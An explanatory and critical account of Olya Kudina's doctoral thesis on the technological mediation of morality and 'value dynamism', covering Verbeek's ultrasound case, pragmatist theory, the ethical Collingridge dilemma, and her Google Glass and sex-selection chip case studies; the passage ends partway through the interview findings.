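# Olya Kudina's doctoral thesis on the technological mediation of morality and value dynamism

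## The thesis and the theory it extends

*The technological mediation of morality* (2019) is a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of technology by Olya Kudina (Olga in the university's catalogue). The University of Twente, in the Dutch city of Enschede, awarded the degree on 17 May 2019. Peter-Paul Verbeek supervised the work, with Michael Nagenborg as co-supervisor. Kudina asks how technologies help to shape the meaning of the values people live by, including the values they use to judge those same technologies. She calls this phenomenon value dynamism. For example, living with a new kind of camera might change what people mean by privacy, and so affect how they judge the camera.

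The cataloguing record for Kudina's book *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (Lexington Books, 2023) describes it as originally published as the dissertation. The book also covers the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which began after the thesis was finished. In the acknowledgements, Kudina credits funding from the Dutch research council NWO, through a programme called "Theorizing Technological Mediation", which aimed at an "empirical-philosophical theory of technology", and from the European Research Council, through a project on value change. Two journal articles published in 2018, both from her doctoral years, discuss cases that the book revisits. One, written with Verbeek, is about Google's camera-equipped glasses. The other, *Accounting for the Moral Significance of Technology*, which Kudina wrote alone, is about a chip that might let parents choose a child's sex before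 conception. She has since moved to Delft University of Technology, where she is an assistant professor with a particular interest in the ethics of AI, according to 4TU's profile *Olya Kudina*.

### From "technology" to particular technologies

Kudina extends the theory of technological mediation, which holds that technologies in use shape how people perceive, act in and interpret the world, and are therefore more than neutral tools. The theory comes out of phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the world as people experience it. Classical phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty set themselves against the natural sciences and hoped to describe reality more authentically than scientists could. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, a paper that shares its main title with Kudina's later thesis, Verbeek argues that they instead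 analysed the relation between human beings and their world: Husserl through consciousness, Merleau-Ponty through perception, and Heidegger through what he called being-in-the-world. The classical phenomenologists mostly saw technology as a threat, an alienating and second-hand way of dealing with reality.

The American philosopher Don Ihde kept the interest in human-world relations but dropped the hostility to technology. He studied particular devices in use instead of asking what Technology does to Humanity. People see through their eyeglasses and hardly notice them, but they look at a thermometer to read the temperature. They may deal with a cash dispenser almost as they would with another person, or leave central heating running unnoticed. The school that grew from this work, called postphenomenology, also owes a good deal to the American pragmatist John Dewey. Kudina explains in her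 book that Ihde valued Dewey because he started from everyday practices, in which people and their surroundings change each other, and so didn't need to begin with a mind separate from a world of objects.

Verbeek uses the radio telescope to show how far mediation can go. The telescope detects radiation that people cannot see and translates it into an image, which astronomers cannot compare with any unaided view. Verbeek adds to Ihde's account the claim that the relation between people and the world comes first, and that it shapes both what the world is for people and what sort of people they are in it. On the ordinary view, the person and the world are already formed before the person picks up a tool and uses it.

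Technologies mediate action as well as perception. Here Verbeek draws on the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who used the word "script" for the behaviour that an artefact prescribes. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a coin lock on a supermarket trolley gets shoppers to bring it back. Designers planned both effects, but technologies also have many other effects that their designers did not plan. Once young people had mobile phones, for example, they made fewer fixed appointments because they could call each other at any time.

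Verbeek extends this idea to moral mediation, the claim that technologies help to shape moral perceptions, choices and actions. Ethics is about how to act, but helping to shape how people act is not enough to give devices a part in it. The weather also shapes how people act, and nobody credits it with a part in ethics. Verbeek therefore needs a case in which a device affects the moral question itself, and the one he works out at length is the prenatal ultrasound scan.

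### The ultrasound scan

At the time of Verbeek's paper, Dutch clinics offered pregnant women two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy. Clinicians also used it to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. At the second, in week twenty, the examiner checked the fetus's whole body for defects, from heart conditions to a cleft lip. The second scan was timed for week twenty because more defects are visible by then and because abortion was legal in the Netherlands, under certain conditions, until week twenty-four.

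Verbeek argues that parents already see the fetus on the ultrasound screen as a person. An eleven-week fetus is less than ten centimetres long, but on the screen it looks about the size of a newborn. The picture leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus seems to float free, as though already born. If the parents can make out the sex, they can start using a name. Many paste the first print into the baby album.

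The same scan also makes the fetus a possible patient. Software helps the obstetrician measure its body, and the parents come to know their future child partly as a set of medical values and risks. A congenital defect that parents would otherwise have discovered at or after birth now looks like preventable suffering, though for many conditions the only way to prevent it is to end the pregnancy. Verbeek describes this as a change from "expecting a child" to "choosing a child".

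The parents cannot easily avoid this, because refusing the scan is also a choice, and a conspicuous one where almost everybody accepts. Verbeek imagines a couple who want nothing from the first scan except a due date. They know the person holding the probe may see the neck fold, and they will find it hard not to read that person's face. If the risk figure is high, only an amniocentesis, a test on fluid drawn from the womb, can give certainty, and Verbeek puts its risk of miscarriage at about 1 in 250. So a couple who came for a first picture of the baby may end up weighing the chance of Down's syndrome against the chance of losing a healthy child.

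These effects can push parents either towards abortion or away from it. Parents who have seen a person on the screen may find abortion harder to contemplate, which is why pro-life campaigners use ultrasound images, while those who have seen a patient may find it easier. In either case, on Verbeek's reading, the scan has made them people who have to decide. The scan also makes fathers feel more involved, and they get time off work more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the pregnancy to the professionals, who may begin to treat her body as a potential danger to the fetus that they ought to monitor.

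It is harder to say how much of this is due to the scanner. Verbeek bases his case on other scholars' studies of pregnancy and on reflection, without interviews of his own. For the claim that the twenty-week scan appears to have increased abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip, he cites only a December 2006 report in the newspaper *Trouw*. The decision he describes also depends on an abortion law, a screening programme and a social norm in favour of testing. In a country that forbade abortion, parents would face a different question after the same scan. Kudina makes a related complaint in her 2023 book, where she writes that members of the whole school have concentrated on the devices and given too little attention to the people who make sense of them and the culture in which they do so.

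### Why agency is shared and the device is still no agent

Verbeek does not conclude that the scanner is a moral agent, even if the scan helps to set the question and influences the answer. Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be able to form intentions and to have some freedom to act on them, and he tests artefacts against both criteria.

Artefacts have no consciousness and cannot act deliberately, but Verbeek observes that they do direct what people do and perceive, and "to direct" is the meaning of the Latin *intendere*. This directing cannot all be traced to somebody's plan, as the mobile phone shows, but it happens only while people with intentions of their own are using the artefact. He therefore concludes that the intentionality is hybrid, belonging to the person and the device in combination, and that strictly speaking there is no "technological intentionality".

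Verbeek is blunter about freedom, which he says artefacts cannot have because they lack minds. But he denies that people have ever been free from outside influence. A driver's choice of speed, for example, depends on the width of the road, the car's engine and whether there are speed cameras. Critics of speed limiters say that behaviour induced by a machine is no longer moral behaviour, and that drivers will grow morally lazy. Verbeek replies that wide roads and gentle bends already encouraged those drivers to go too fast. He redefines freedom as a person's ability to relate to whatever determines them. Parents who have had the scan are free in this sense because they can reflect on the position it has put them in before they decide, though they cannot decide as if the scan did not exist.

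Verbeek borrows an example from Latour, the American debate over whether guns kill people or people kill people. Fewer fights would end in a killing in a society without guns, because holding a gun makes someone a potential gunman. Still, nobody would hold the gun responsible for a shooting. Verbeek attributes agency to the person and the gun together, and he insists that this does not reduce human responsibility.

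Aaron Smith opposed this view in 2003, arguing that even very complicated situations always have a human "prime mover", however hard to find. Verbeek replies that insisting on a prime mover fails to take the moral importance of technology seriously, but this seems merely to restate the disagreement. His argument from Latin etymology is also weak. His better argument is that without the scan, the parents would face no decision, or would make it on a different basis. This shows that the decision depends on the device, but not that the device helps make it. A critic could accept every detail of the ultrasound case and still reserve the word "agency" for the parents and their doctors.

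Kudina's argument needs only the claim that people's moral judgements depend on the technologies around them, which is weaker than the claim that technologies have moral agency. In her article on sex selection, she retells the ultrasound case and says plainly that mediation implies no moral agency in technologies themselves. Like Verbeek, she holds that moral agency belongs to the entanglement of people and devices.

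### The standards themselves

Verbeek describes how the scan changes what the parents see and what they have to decide, but he has less to say about the standards they decide by. Kudina argues in her book that his fullest statement of the theory, from 2011, treated values only as a consequence of mediation. In her view, values are also "moral infrastructure" that people bring to a device and use to interpret it, and their meaning may change in the process.

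Her 2018 version of the ultrasound case already leans this way. Verbeek's analysis leads up to the decision about the pregnancy, whereas Kudina's ends with the value of care and the forms it can take once parents can see the unborn child and learn of its possible conditions. For example, caring for an unborn child might once have meant eating well and waiting, and may now include having it tested.

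The gap is perhaps narrower than Kudina makes it sound. Verbeek himself remarks that where scans are normal, people tend to think it irresponsible to go without one, which is surely a change in what responsible parenthood requires. He noticed the change but, if Kudina is right, had no account of how such changes happen, what the people involved contribute to them, and what happens to an ethical judgement of the scan when the scan has helped shape the standard.

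Another philosopher, Lorenzo Magnani, argued in 2007 that people and technologies "fold into" each other, and that morality in a technological world is therefore always being reinvented. Kudina finds this conclusion persuasive but thinks his reasoning is faulty. She objects that Magnani treats both people and things as instruments for bringing about ethical effects, and so overlooks how technologies affect the way people conduct ethics. In her view, the design of devices makes some options more prominent and hides others, but does not dictate values, because people still have to make sense of the result.

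If Kudina is right, judging a technology in advance becomes even harder. In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that nobody can foresee a technology's effects on society while it is still new and easy to steer, and that by the time people know those effects, the technology is so entrenched that they can hardly change it. Kudina adds that the values people judge it by may also have changed by then.

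## Value dynamism: definition, arguments and objections

In the abstract of her thesis, Kudina describes value dynamism only in outline. In the book Kudina is more exact. Technologies, she writes, reveal the conceptions of a value that people already hold, and so help to reaffirm them, shift the accents between them, challenge the dominant definition and make new meanings possible. Examples from the book show how much these effects differ:

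- Revealing a meaning. When governments introduced contact-tracing apps in 2020, people who had rarely needed to spell out their views on privacy or solidarity began to argue about both. Some refused the apps. Others switched them on when they went out and off again when they reached a gathering.
- Reaffirming it. Some owners of Amazon's Ring, a doorbell with a video camera, changed its settings or stopped using it for a while to spare other people's privacy. They evidently still cared about privacy.
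- Shifting emphasis. A polite host in the 1960s offered visitors a cigarette. A host who did so today would seem inconsiderate, because health now counts for more.
- Challenging the dominant definition. Technology companies often define privacy as control over one's own information. Ring gives its owner that control while it films passers-by, who have none.
- Enabling a new meaning. The contraceptive pill loosened the connection between sex and reproduction, which allowed people to value homosexuality in new ways.

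Someone who discovered through the apps what privacy meant to them might still mean the same thing by it as before. After the contraceptive pill, by contrast, people judged sexual conduct by different standards.

### Dewey's doctor and Walzer's two moralities

The claim that a doorbell can change a value assumes that values can change. Philosophers in the Platonic tradition hold that values are intrinsic and factual, regardless of what anyone thinks. On their view, a new device might change how people understand privacy, but not privacy itself. If values are merely preferences, they change all the time and the change hardly matters. Kudina turns to John Dewey because he rejected both views. He thought that eternal values had become disconnected from the lives they were supposed to guide, and that mere preferences could not guide anyone.

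Dewey called values "ends-in-view", meaning working aims that people act on, test by the results and adjust. His example is a doctor examining a patient. The doctor starts with a general idea of health, but has to work out from the patient's history and condition what health would be for this patient. The general idea itself grew out of many earlier examinations, in which doctors found out what people suffer from and how to treat it.

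The example contains two processes, and only the second changes the value. First, a doctor decides that health, for an old man with a weak heart, means being able to climb his own stairs. This applies the idea of health to a case. The idea changes only if many such decisions accumulate and doctors begin to mean something different by the word. A new instrument could contribute to either process. Kudina notes that pragmatists considered the material setting of human practices only in passing, and she wants to bring technologies back into the analysis.

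She also uses Michael Walzer's 1994 distinction between thin and thick morality. Thin morality is the few moral ideas that people share despite their differences, while thick morality belongs to a particular culture and includes qualifications, compromises and disagreements. According to Kudina, people first apply the thin meaning of a value to a new technology. For example, they share a vague sense that privacy is at stake, and they thicken it as they work out what the technology might do to them.

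Walzer himself wrote that morality is "thick from the beginning" and appears thin only on special occasions. He was correcting philosophers who start from thin universal principles and then adapt them to circumstances. Kudina quotes the passage, but her sequence is close to the one he was correcting. She could reply that strangers arguing about a new device share only the thin meaning. But each of them would already have a thick meaning, which the argument might simply reveal.

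### Technomoral change

Tsjalling Swierstra had been studying how technologies change morality for some years before Kudina finished her thesis. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), he distinguishes hard impacts from soft ones. An exploding reactor is a hard impact because experts can measure the harm and trace its cause, and almost everyone agrees that it is harm. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, norms and aspirations, and in the meanings they attach to the world. Worries about soft impacts date back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates fears that the alphabet will weaken people's memories and give the masses access to knowledge meant for their natural rulers.

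According to Swierstra, people mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a technology destabilises a routine, people start to argue, and the argument may or may not settle into a new routine. He and Arie Rip had earlier summarised this in a formula that Kudina adopts: "Ethics is 'hot' morality; morality is 'cold' ethics." One of his examples is a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride pass for a virgin. A religious authority objected that it would encourage illicit sex. Swierstra points out that Dutch religious authorities had given similar warnings about the contraceptive pill a few decades earlier, and that sexual morality did then change.

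Like Swierstra, Kudina draws on Dewey, but she works on a smaller scale. Swierstra and his colleagues developed their approach to improve policy debates, so they look at whole societies over long periods. Kudina starts with individuals and what a value means to them now. From Swierstra's group she takes the observation that general principles, such as human flourishing, change very slowly, while people keep reopening concrete questions, such as whether parents should have their newborn's whole genome sequenced. Concrete questions are therefore the best place to observe values changing. She regards value dynamism as the first step in the longer process that Swierstra's group studies, and admits that the border between the two approaches is not sharp.

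She also objects to the idea that technologies affect values only by disrupting them. Walzer thought that people discover their thin morality in times of crisis, and Swierstra and Rip likewise start from disruption. Kudina argues that no crisis is necessary. Dewey held that any new object people come across may reinforce their habits, redirect them or arouse others, so a technology might strengthen a value or open up a new practice without upsetting anybody. This is plausible, but it makes value dynamism harder to study. When people quarrel about a device, they explain what they mean by privacy, and a researcher has much less to record if they gradually take up a new habit and nobody objects.

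### Local changes, shared changes and new values

In 2022 Kudina and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three kinds of value change, which she explains in the book. Each begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong before they can say what. They then try out the values they already have.

Sometimes an existing value is adequate once people reinterpret it. If the new interpretation remains limited to the technology that prompted it, van de Poel and Kudina call the change value dynamism. For example, a Ring owner may come to think that privacy includes the privacy of passers-by.

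If the reinterpretation spreads through society and people apply it to other technologies, the change is value adaptation. Kudina's example is the right to be forgotten. In the 1980s and 1990s, people valued digital technology for its promise of unlimited memory and access to any information from anywhere. Then they found they could not erase the traces they left online. Many asked search engines to remove information about them, some went to court, and the European Union eventually recognised a legal right to be forgotten.

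Value emergence occurs when people cannot solve a problem by reworking the values they have. On this account, sustainability began as an ad hoc response to local damage from activities such as deforestation and coal mining. At that stage, Kudina calls it a "proto-value". It became a general value in the twentieth century, after the world wars and several nuclear accidents, and as the mass media made environmental damage known worldwide.

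These kinds are hard to distinguish. Kudina says that remembering and forgetting had both been values all along, so with the right to be forgotten, people may have changed their priorities without changing what either value meant. Sustainability had long been a local concern, so it could equally count as an old value that spread, which would make it a case of adaptation.

The typology also narrows the term value dynamism to reinterpretations that stay local, whereas Kudina's own definition covers everything from bringing out an old meaning to creating a new one, however widely people adopt the result. Kudina uses both senses in the book, and explains that value dynamism is only the first step on van de Poel's account, while on hers it helps to clarify how people interpret values in general. The typology also fits poorly with her claim that no crisis is necessary, because every change in it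 starts from discomfort. Discomfort is milder than a crisis, but the typology still leaves out any technology that strengthens a value without puzzling anybody.

### Judging by a standard that moves

Value dynamism creates a difficulty for anyone who has to judge a technology. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, their article on Google's glasses, took up this ethical version of Collingridge's dilemma, and Kudina returns to it at the end of the book. Its premises are roughly these:

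1. To judge a technology ethically, people apply values such as privacy.
2. Using the technology may change what those values mean.
3. Nobody can know how until people have begun to use it.
4. By the time they know, the technology has become hard to change.

People who judge a technology early may therefore rely on standards they will have given up by the time they live with it. If they wait, they can do little about what they find.

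The third and fourth premises closely resemble what Collingridge had already said about a technology's effects on society. The second premise adds a problem that better knowledge would not solve. Suppose the Dutch religious authorities had foreseen exactly how the pill would change sexual morality. They would have condemned it even more firmly, and people who grew up after the change would have thought them wrong. Swierstra says that the authorities' fears were well grounded, though most of his readers would not call the result moral corruption. With perfect foresight, everybody would have known what was going to change, but not whose moral standard to judge it by. Kudina comes close to this point when she writes that a technology may already have altered the values by which people judge its effects, but she treats the dilemma mainly as a problem of anticipation.

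She finds two existing responses insufficient. Swierstra, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding write technomoral scenarios, which are structured stories about how a technology and morality might develop together. They describe the moral landscape that the technology will enter, work out which routines it could destabilise, and base the scenario on plausible outcomes of the resulting arguments. Kudina thinks such scenarios are good at provoking discussion. But they are often set in a distant future, where value change is easier to see, and they show how it might turn out without explaining how it happens.

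Van de Poel distrusts forecasts of this sort. He points to the unexpected social effects of smartphones and the unforeseen risks of the Fukushima nuclear plant, and he worries that scenarios distract the public from real ethical issues. He would regulate each new technology as an experiment on society, using four principles from bioethics that he divides into sixteen conditions. Kudina replies that responsible experimenters need some idea of how moral standards may develop. Otherwise they might finish a careful trial and find that people no longer judge its results by the values it was supposed to protect. Van de Poel's approach does have one advantage over hers. Unlike a study of what people mean by privacy, introducing a technology piecemeal may make it easier to withdraw, which weakens the fourth premise. Kudina and Verbeek propose a more modest kind of anticipation, based on what people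 already say about a new device.

Whether there is a dilemma depends on the kind of value dynamism. If doorbell cameras reveal that people always expected some privacy on the pavement, the standard already existed, and early critics could have found it by asking people. If the cameras reaffirm the value, the standard becomes firmer. A shift in emphasis is more troublesome, because it can reverse a verdict even if every value keeps its meaning. A challenge to the dominant definition matters only if people give that definition up.

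The dilemma is clearest when a technology leads people to understand a value in a new way and they then use that new meaning to judge the technology. The new meaning need not spread to other people, so even the local reinterpretations in the 2022 typology would be enough. But the value must have changed, and the doctor who works out what health means for one patient does not change it. To show that a value has changed, a researcher would have to know what people meant by it both before and after the technology arrived.

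### The charge of relativism

If values change with technologies, it may seem that no value is better than any other. The philosopher Joseph Pitt called this a standard worry about theories of changing values: "Aren't we doomed to relativism?" Swierstra finds a related worry in Kant, who thought morality could not change because, if it did, people could rightly condemn someone today for doing what had been a duty yesterday. Swierstra says most ethicists still ignore moral change because they fear that admitting it would make them relativists.

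Drawing on Dewey, Kudina answers that values are more than likings, because they come out of earlier situations in which they helped people decide what to do, and they must prove useful again in new ones. Shared moral ideas deserve some trust because they have worked repeatedly. They also depend on people's actual surroundings, which nobody can change just by wishing. Values can therefore develop without being arbitrary, much as doctors' idea of health can develop without making medicine a matter of taste.

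This answers the charge that anything goes, but not a harder version of it. If the test of a value is whether it gets people out of a difficulty, they can also get out of the difficulty by ceasing to mind it. Suppose that doorbell cameras make a whole street uneasy, and that ten years later nobody there thinks about them. The neighbours may have learned that the cameras do little harm, or they may have lost something and forgotten that they ever had it. Swierstra describes enthusiasts who argue that values will always adapt in the end, because people were appalled by vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation and then accepted them. He rejects this view because societies shape technologies too. That is true, but it does not show which adaptations are improvements. Kudina needs a way to tell learning from habituation, and the claim that a value works does not provide one.

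### Ethics without prescriptions

Kudina follows Dewey and Verbeek, who would probably both have been wary of supplying a general criterion. Dewey wrote that moral theory does not offer "a table of commandments in a catechism", though it can help people make their own choices more intelligently. Verbeek wants ethicists to accompany a technology's development and help designers, users and policy-makers understand how it affects people's lives, rather than act as border guards who decide which technologies may enter human life.

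A critic could object that ethicists who accompany a technology have already accepted it. Verbeek's guiding question is how to live a good life with technologies, which seems to presuppose that the technologies will stay. But Kudina includes non-users among the people ethicists should inform, and non-use and regulation among the decisions they should support. On her view, people can still reject a technology, although ethicists will not tell them to do so.

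Leaving a decision to the people concerned is easier when it mainly affects the person who makes it. People who refused contact-tracing apps, however, may have protected their own privacy while putting other people's health at some risk, and governments had to decide whether to make the apps compulsory, as Kudina reports that China and South Korea did. An ethicist who studied what privacy and solidarity meant to everyone involved could have told a government what was at stake, but not which value should prevail.

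Verbeek is also less neutral than he sounds. He wants ethicists to consider the quality of the interaction between people and technologies, which requires some idea of what a good interaction is. If he and Kudina spelled out that idea, they could also say how far short of it a technology must fall before people should refuse it.

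## The case studies: Google Glass and the sex selection chip

Finding out whether a device has changed what people mean by a value requires studying those people, and critics doubted that postphenomenologists had the methods to do it. Kudina addresses the charge that postphenomenology is "not empirical enough", which Aagaard and colleagues repeated in a 2018 volume on the school's methods. Postphenomenologists often worked from science magazines or their own lives, as Ihde did when he wrote about his medical implants. In 2010, Annemarie Mol objected to inflating "a single person's self-ethnography to grandiose proportions". The charge of not being empirical enough also applies to Verbeek's ultrasound case.

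Kudina conducted two case studies. For the first, she read comments under a YouTube video about Google Glass, and for the second, she interviewed people about a sex selection chip that was not yet on sale.

### Appropriation before use

Both case studies examine appropriation, the process by which people take up a technology, make sense of it and fit it into their lives. Sociologists had already used the word in research on how households "tame" new devices, where appropriation begins when somebody buys a device and takes it home. Verbeek suggested in 2015 that philosophers could study it too, and Kudina drops the requirement of a purchase. She argues that people also appropriate technologies "projectively", long before they touch them, through advertisements, news reports, hopes and fears.

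Kudina started from the sticker that many people put over their laptop's webcam. People who do this may never have mentioned privacy, but the sticker shows that they mind being watched. She expected a camera worn on the face to provoke more of this behaviour and more argument.

Under Kudina's definition, appropriation never fails, because someone who decides to have nothing to do with a device has also made sense of it. This allows her to study devices that hardly anyone owns. But mediation theory is about technologies in use, and in projective appropriation nobody is using the device. Kudina answers that promises and fears already affect how people think about their values. That may be true, but then the publicity is influencing their thinking, and they might think quite differently once they have the device.

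### Ninety-six comments

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a camera and a small screen above the right eye. The wearer could search the internet, read messages and take pictures by speaking, tapping the frame or winking. In 2013 Google began selling it to a limited number of testers, mostly in the United States, and some businesses soon declared themselves "Glass-free zones". Kudina could not easily find people around her who had encountered the device, so she looked on YouTube instead.

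Kudina chose a satirical video guide to Glass etiquette that the technology site Mashable had released on 16 May 2013. It lasts less than two minutes and shows people wearing Glass on a date, in the toilet and in the middle of conversations, as a lesson in how not to be a "Glasshole". Between April and June 2014, she collected the video's 2,064 comments. She discarded promotional messages, strings of symbols and very short reactions, and hand-coded the 96 remaining comments that dealt with uses of Glass. A concern had to appear at least ten times to count as a theme, though she also considered single comments that fitted no pattern.

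Kudina found several meanings of privacy in the comments and analysed four in detail. One is the privacy of communication. Commenters imagined talking to someone who might be reading a text message or filming them, and Kudina concludes that Glass threatens the attention people need from each other in conversation. Another is the privacy of experience and memory. One commenter recommended going dirt-biking without showing it to the whole internet, and Kudina connects this to a wish to form good memories and to the right to be forgotten.

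People disagreed openly about privacy in public spaces. One person wanted Glass banned because anybody could film anybody, and another asked sarcastically whether people had any expectation of privacy in public. Kudina thinks they do, and argues that people need "civil inattention", the courtesy strangers normally show each other by not looking too closely, to be at ease in public. Security cameras also record people in the street, but the law limits what their operators may do with the recordings. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up in view of others.

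The remaining meaning of privacy is limited access to the self. One commenter dreaded being in the gym sauna when "some GlassHole" walked in. The commenter recalled the irritation in 1990 of hearing a self-important person make a call on a Motorola "brick" in the grocery queue, and predicted that Glass would be "50x as intrusive". Kudina finds a concern for bodily privacy and dignity in this, and takes the comparison as a sign that ideas of proper behaviour changed after mobile phones arrived. The comment is good evidence of the concern, but people objected to being filmed undressed long before Glass, so the commenter did not need a new idea of privacy to object to this new way of violating it.

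### Google's definition and the commenters'

Google promised to put people "back in control of your technology". Glass copied every recording to Google's servers automatically, and its wearer decided whom to share it with. As with the Ring doorbell, privacy here meant control over information, which is also the dominant definition in law. The people in front of the camera had to rely on signals such as a lit screen, a red light and the sound of voice commands, which data protection authorities considered insufficient. Google added in its 2014 etiquette guide that wearers should ask permission before recording people.

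Kudina describes signals that alert bystanders when Google Glass is filming, but elsewhere she writes that the first working version could not notify them at all. This inconsistency matters because her account of public space depends on people being unable to tell whether a wearer is filming.

But even a perfect signal would not have resolved every complaint. If someone suspects their date of reading messages on Glass, no sharing setting would help, because they aren't worried about where a recording will end up. The study's most useful result is that a company that asked only who controls the data would have missed much of what annoyed people about the device.

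### Whether the meaning of privacy changed

Kudina concludes that what people mean by privacy changes in relation to Glass. She also writes that the commenters exposed tacit understandings of privacy that they already had. Her evidence supports the second claim much better than the first, because she collected reactions from a single period and had no record of what the same people, or comparable ones, had thought before Glass. She calls the study exploratory and says it does not represent the public.

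The choice of video makes the comments harder to interpret. Viewers had just watched a satire in which rude people wore Glass on a date and in the toilet, and some of them then complained about its use on dates and in saunas. They might have raised other concerns under a video of a surgeon or a cyclist using the device.

The commenters often did not mention privacy. Kudina acknowledges this and explains that she inferred from context that certain situations were about privacy. But a reader could as easily classify the complaint about inattentive conversation as one about manners, and the complaint about dirt-biking videos as one about showing off. On that reading, Glass affected several values, each of which kept its old meaning. Kudina also remarks that the commenters mostly associated privacy with surveillance. Many feared that Google would collect their data and pass it to governments,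 which fits the definition of privacy as control over information fairly well.

The study shows a challenge to a dominant definition, which is one of the things Kudina means by value dynamism, but it does not show that people gave up that definition or formed a new one.

### Just in time

*Ethics from Within* presents the study as a response to the ethical Collingridge dilemma, in which ethicists judge a technology either too early or too late. It proposes judging a device just in time, when enough people have encountered or heard of it to argue about their values and the manufacturer can still change it.

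Kudina suggests that designers could have used her findings to redesign Google Glass. It was a good candidate because Google was still testing it in 2014, withdrew it for redesign in 2015 and released a business version in 2017. The designers would have learned, for example, that bystanders cared about the wearer's attention as well as the recording. But the etiquette guides from Google and Mashable show that both companies had already noticed much of the trouble, so her analysis would mainly have helped to sort known complaints.

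It is less clear that such a study anticipates moral change, as Kudina and Verbeek hope. If a researcher had interviewed the people in that grocery queue in 1990, they would have said that calling someone from a shop was rude. Their answers would have been an accurate record of their standard, but would not have shown whether they would still hold it years later, when they had phones themselves. The 96 comments have the same limitation. They can help a designer who wants to respect people's current standards, but the dilemma arises because those standards may change.

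Kudina and Verbeek could reply that they promise only modest anticipation, and that ethicists can repeat the exercise as a technology spreads. Repeated studies would show change over time, but the later ones would come when the technology was harder to alter, so they would ease the dilemma without removing it. Kudina thinks the question remains open, because later products such as Snap's Spectacles and Microsoft's HoloLens also have cameras.

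### The chip

The second technology was further from use. Dutch researchers had developed a microfluidic chip, a device that handles tiny amounts of liquid, to help fertility clinics select healthy sperm. It can also analyse the chromosomes of individual sperm cells. A sperm cell normally carries either an X chromosome, which leads to a girl, or a Y chromosome, which leads to a boy. The X is longer and heavier, so a sensitive enough chip could in principle divide a sample into two groups by weight. A couple could then inseminate at home with the group they wanted, using something like a disposable syringe. One writer imagined the chip selling "for 12.95 at the drugstore".

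When Kudina first wrote about the chip, in 2018, the available methods were far more expensive. Clinics could sort sperm with a fluorescent dye or by passing it through a protein solution. By Kudina's figures, sorting produced the desired sex in 75 to 85 per cent of cases and cost $1,300 to $3,400 per attempt. Clinics could also create embryos by in vitro fertilisation, remove one cell from each at the eight-cell stage and test its chromosomes. This was about 99 per cent accurate and cost $18,000 to $25,000, and the woman often needed several attempts to become pregnant.

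The chip promised a reliable result without surgery or discarded embryos. But Kudina gives no measured accuracy for it, and nobody knew how it would handle sperm with an extra or missing chromosome. Its developers had shown that it could measure certain characteristics of sperm, but were not pursuing sex selection in humans. Many countries also forbade choosing a child's sex for non-medical reasons.

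In her 2018 article, Kudina used published research to work out what might happen if the chip were sold anyway. Couples who chose a child's sex at home would have more privacy, and might regard the procedure as more natural than treatment in a clinic. The prospective father would be more involved, which could make the couple more equal or give him more power over the decision. Parents might come to see themselves as customers. If the test were cheap and easy, people who had never thought of choosing could come under pressure to do so and would have to explain why they didn't.

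She also addressed the argument, made by opponents of sex selection such as the philosopher Michael Sandel, that good parents accept the child they get. Kudina replied that this takes the unpredictability of reproduction for granted, whereas parents can now choose the sex. But an opponent can grant that choice is possible and still think that a good parent would decline it. Acceptance might even count for more when parents have an alternative. Parents would also still need to accept whatever the chip could not settle, including, as Kudina points out, the child's own preferences and identity.

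### Seven interviews

All of this was conjecture about how people might think. Kudina later reported interviews with actual people, which very probably date from her doctoral years, since the University of Twente's ethics committee approved them. In the book's conclusion she still refers to the appropriation study "in this dissertation". The abstract of her thesis mentions "empirical and philosophical investigations" but does not list the cases, so it does not show whether they included these interviews. The book's introduction mentions studies with clinicians and prospective users of the chip, but the chapter on the chip covers only seven Dutch adults, whom Kudina interviewed as members of the public.

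Kudina used Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis, a method psychologists developed in the 1990s to study closely how a small number of people make sense of an experience. The researcher conducts long, loosely structured interviews, transcribes them word for word, and reads each transcript several times for themes before comparing it with the others. Practitioners call this a "double hermeneutics" because the researcher interprets how participants interpret their experience.

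Verbeek, Kudina's supervisor, had recommended conversation analysis, in which researchers record everyday talk and study how speakers take turns, assign blame and claim authority. Kudina disagreed because she wanted to know what people thought about the chip, and conversation analysts attend mainly to how people speak. They also prefer naturally occurring conversations, and few people were talking about sperm-sorting chips.

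Interviews have an advantage over YouTube comments because the researcher can ask people what they mean. One participant, Paul (all names are pseudonyms), made an obscure remark about life in old age. When Kudina asked him to explain, he said that old people in poor health must be allowed to end their lives, and that sex selection must therefore be allowed too.

The method did not fit the case perfectly. Researchers normally use it with fairly similar people who have been through the same thing, often an illness. Kudina's participants were between 26 and 56 years old, worked in different occupations or not at all, and had no experience of the chip. All were born and lived in the Netherlands. She recruited them from several provinces because people in the Randstad, the urban west of the country, seem less hesitant about new technology. But all seven came from Limburg, Noord-Brabant, Gelderland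 and Overijssel, which lie outside the Randstad, so the group may have been unusually hesitant.

Surveys suggest that reluctance was common elsewhere too. In a 1996 study for the Rathenau Institute, which Kudina cites, 78 per cent of Dutch respondents condemned sex selection for non-medical reasons. Progress Educational Trust has since asked representative samples in four European countries whether people paying for fertility treatment should be able to choose their child's sex, and a majority in the Netherlands did not support it. The two surveys covered different questions, so they cannot show a trend. Nor can they show what respondents meant by the values behind their answers, which Kudina's interviews were designed to find out.

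### Good parents, nature and freedom

Good parenthood came up in all seven interviews. The participants thought parents should love a child unconditionally and be open to whoever it turns out to be. As Lucy put it, "you have to do with whatever you get". Several worried that parents who had chosen a girl would expect her to behave like one. They thought the chip would do less harm if parents stayed flexible and let children work out their own identity.

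The participants also valued naturalness, although they knew that technology already affects what people call natural, from the shape of tomatoes to in vitro fertilisation. They regarded a new life as a gift or a miracle that the chip might damage. Anouk asked, "May we really determine everything?" Kudina notes that the chip confirmed an existing value for one participant, who did not consider the chance to choose a child's sex reason enough to give up natural conception.

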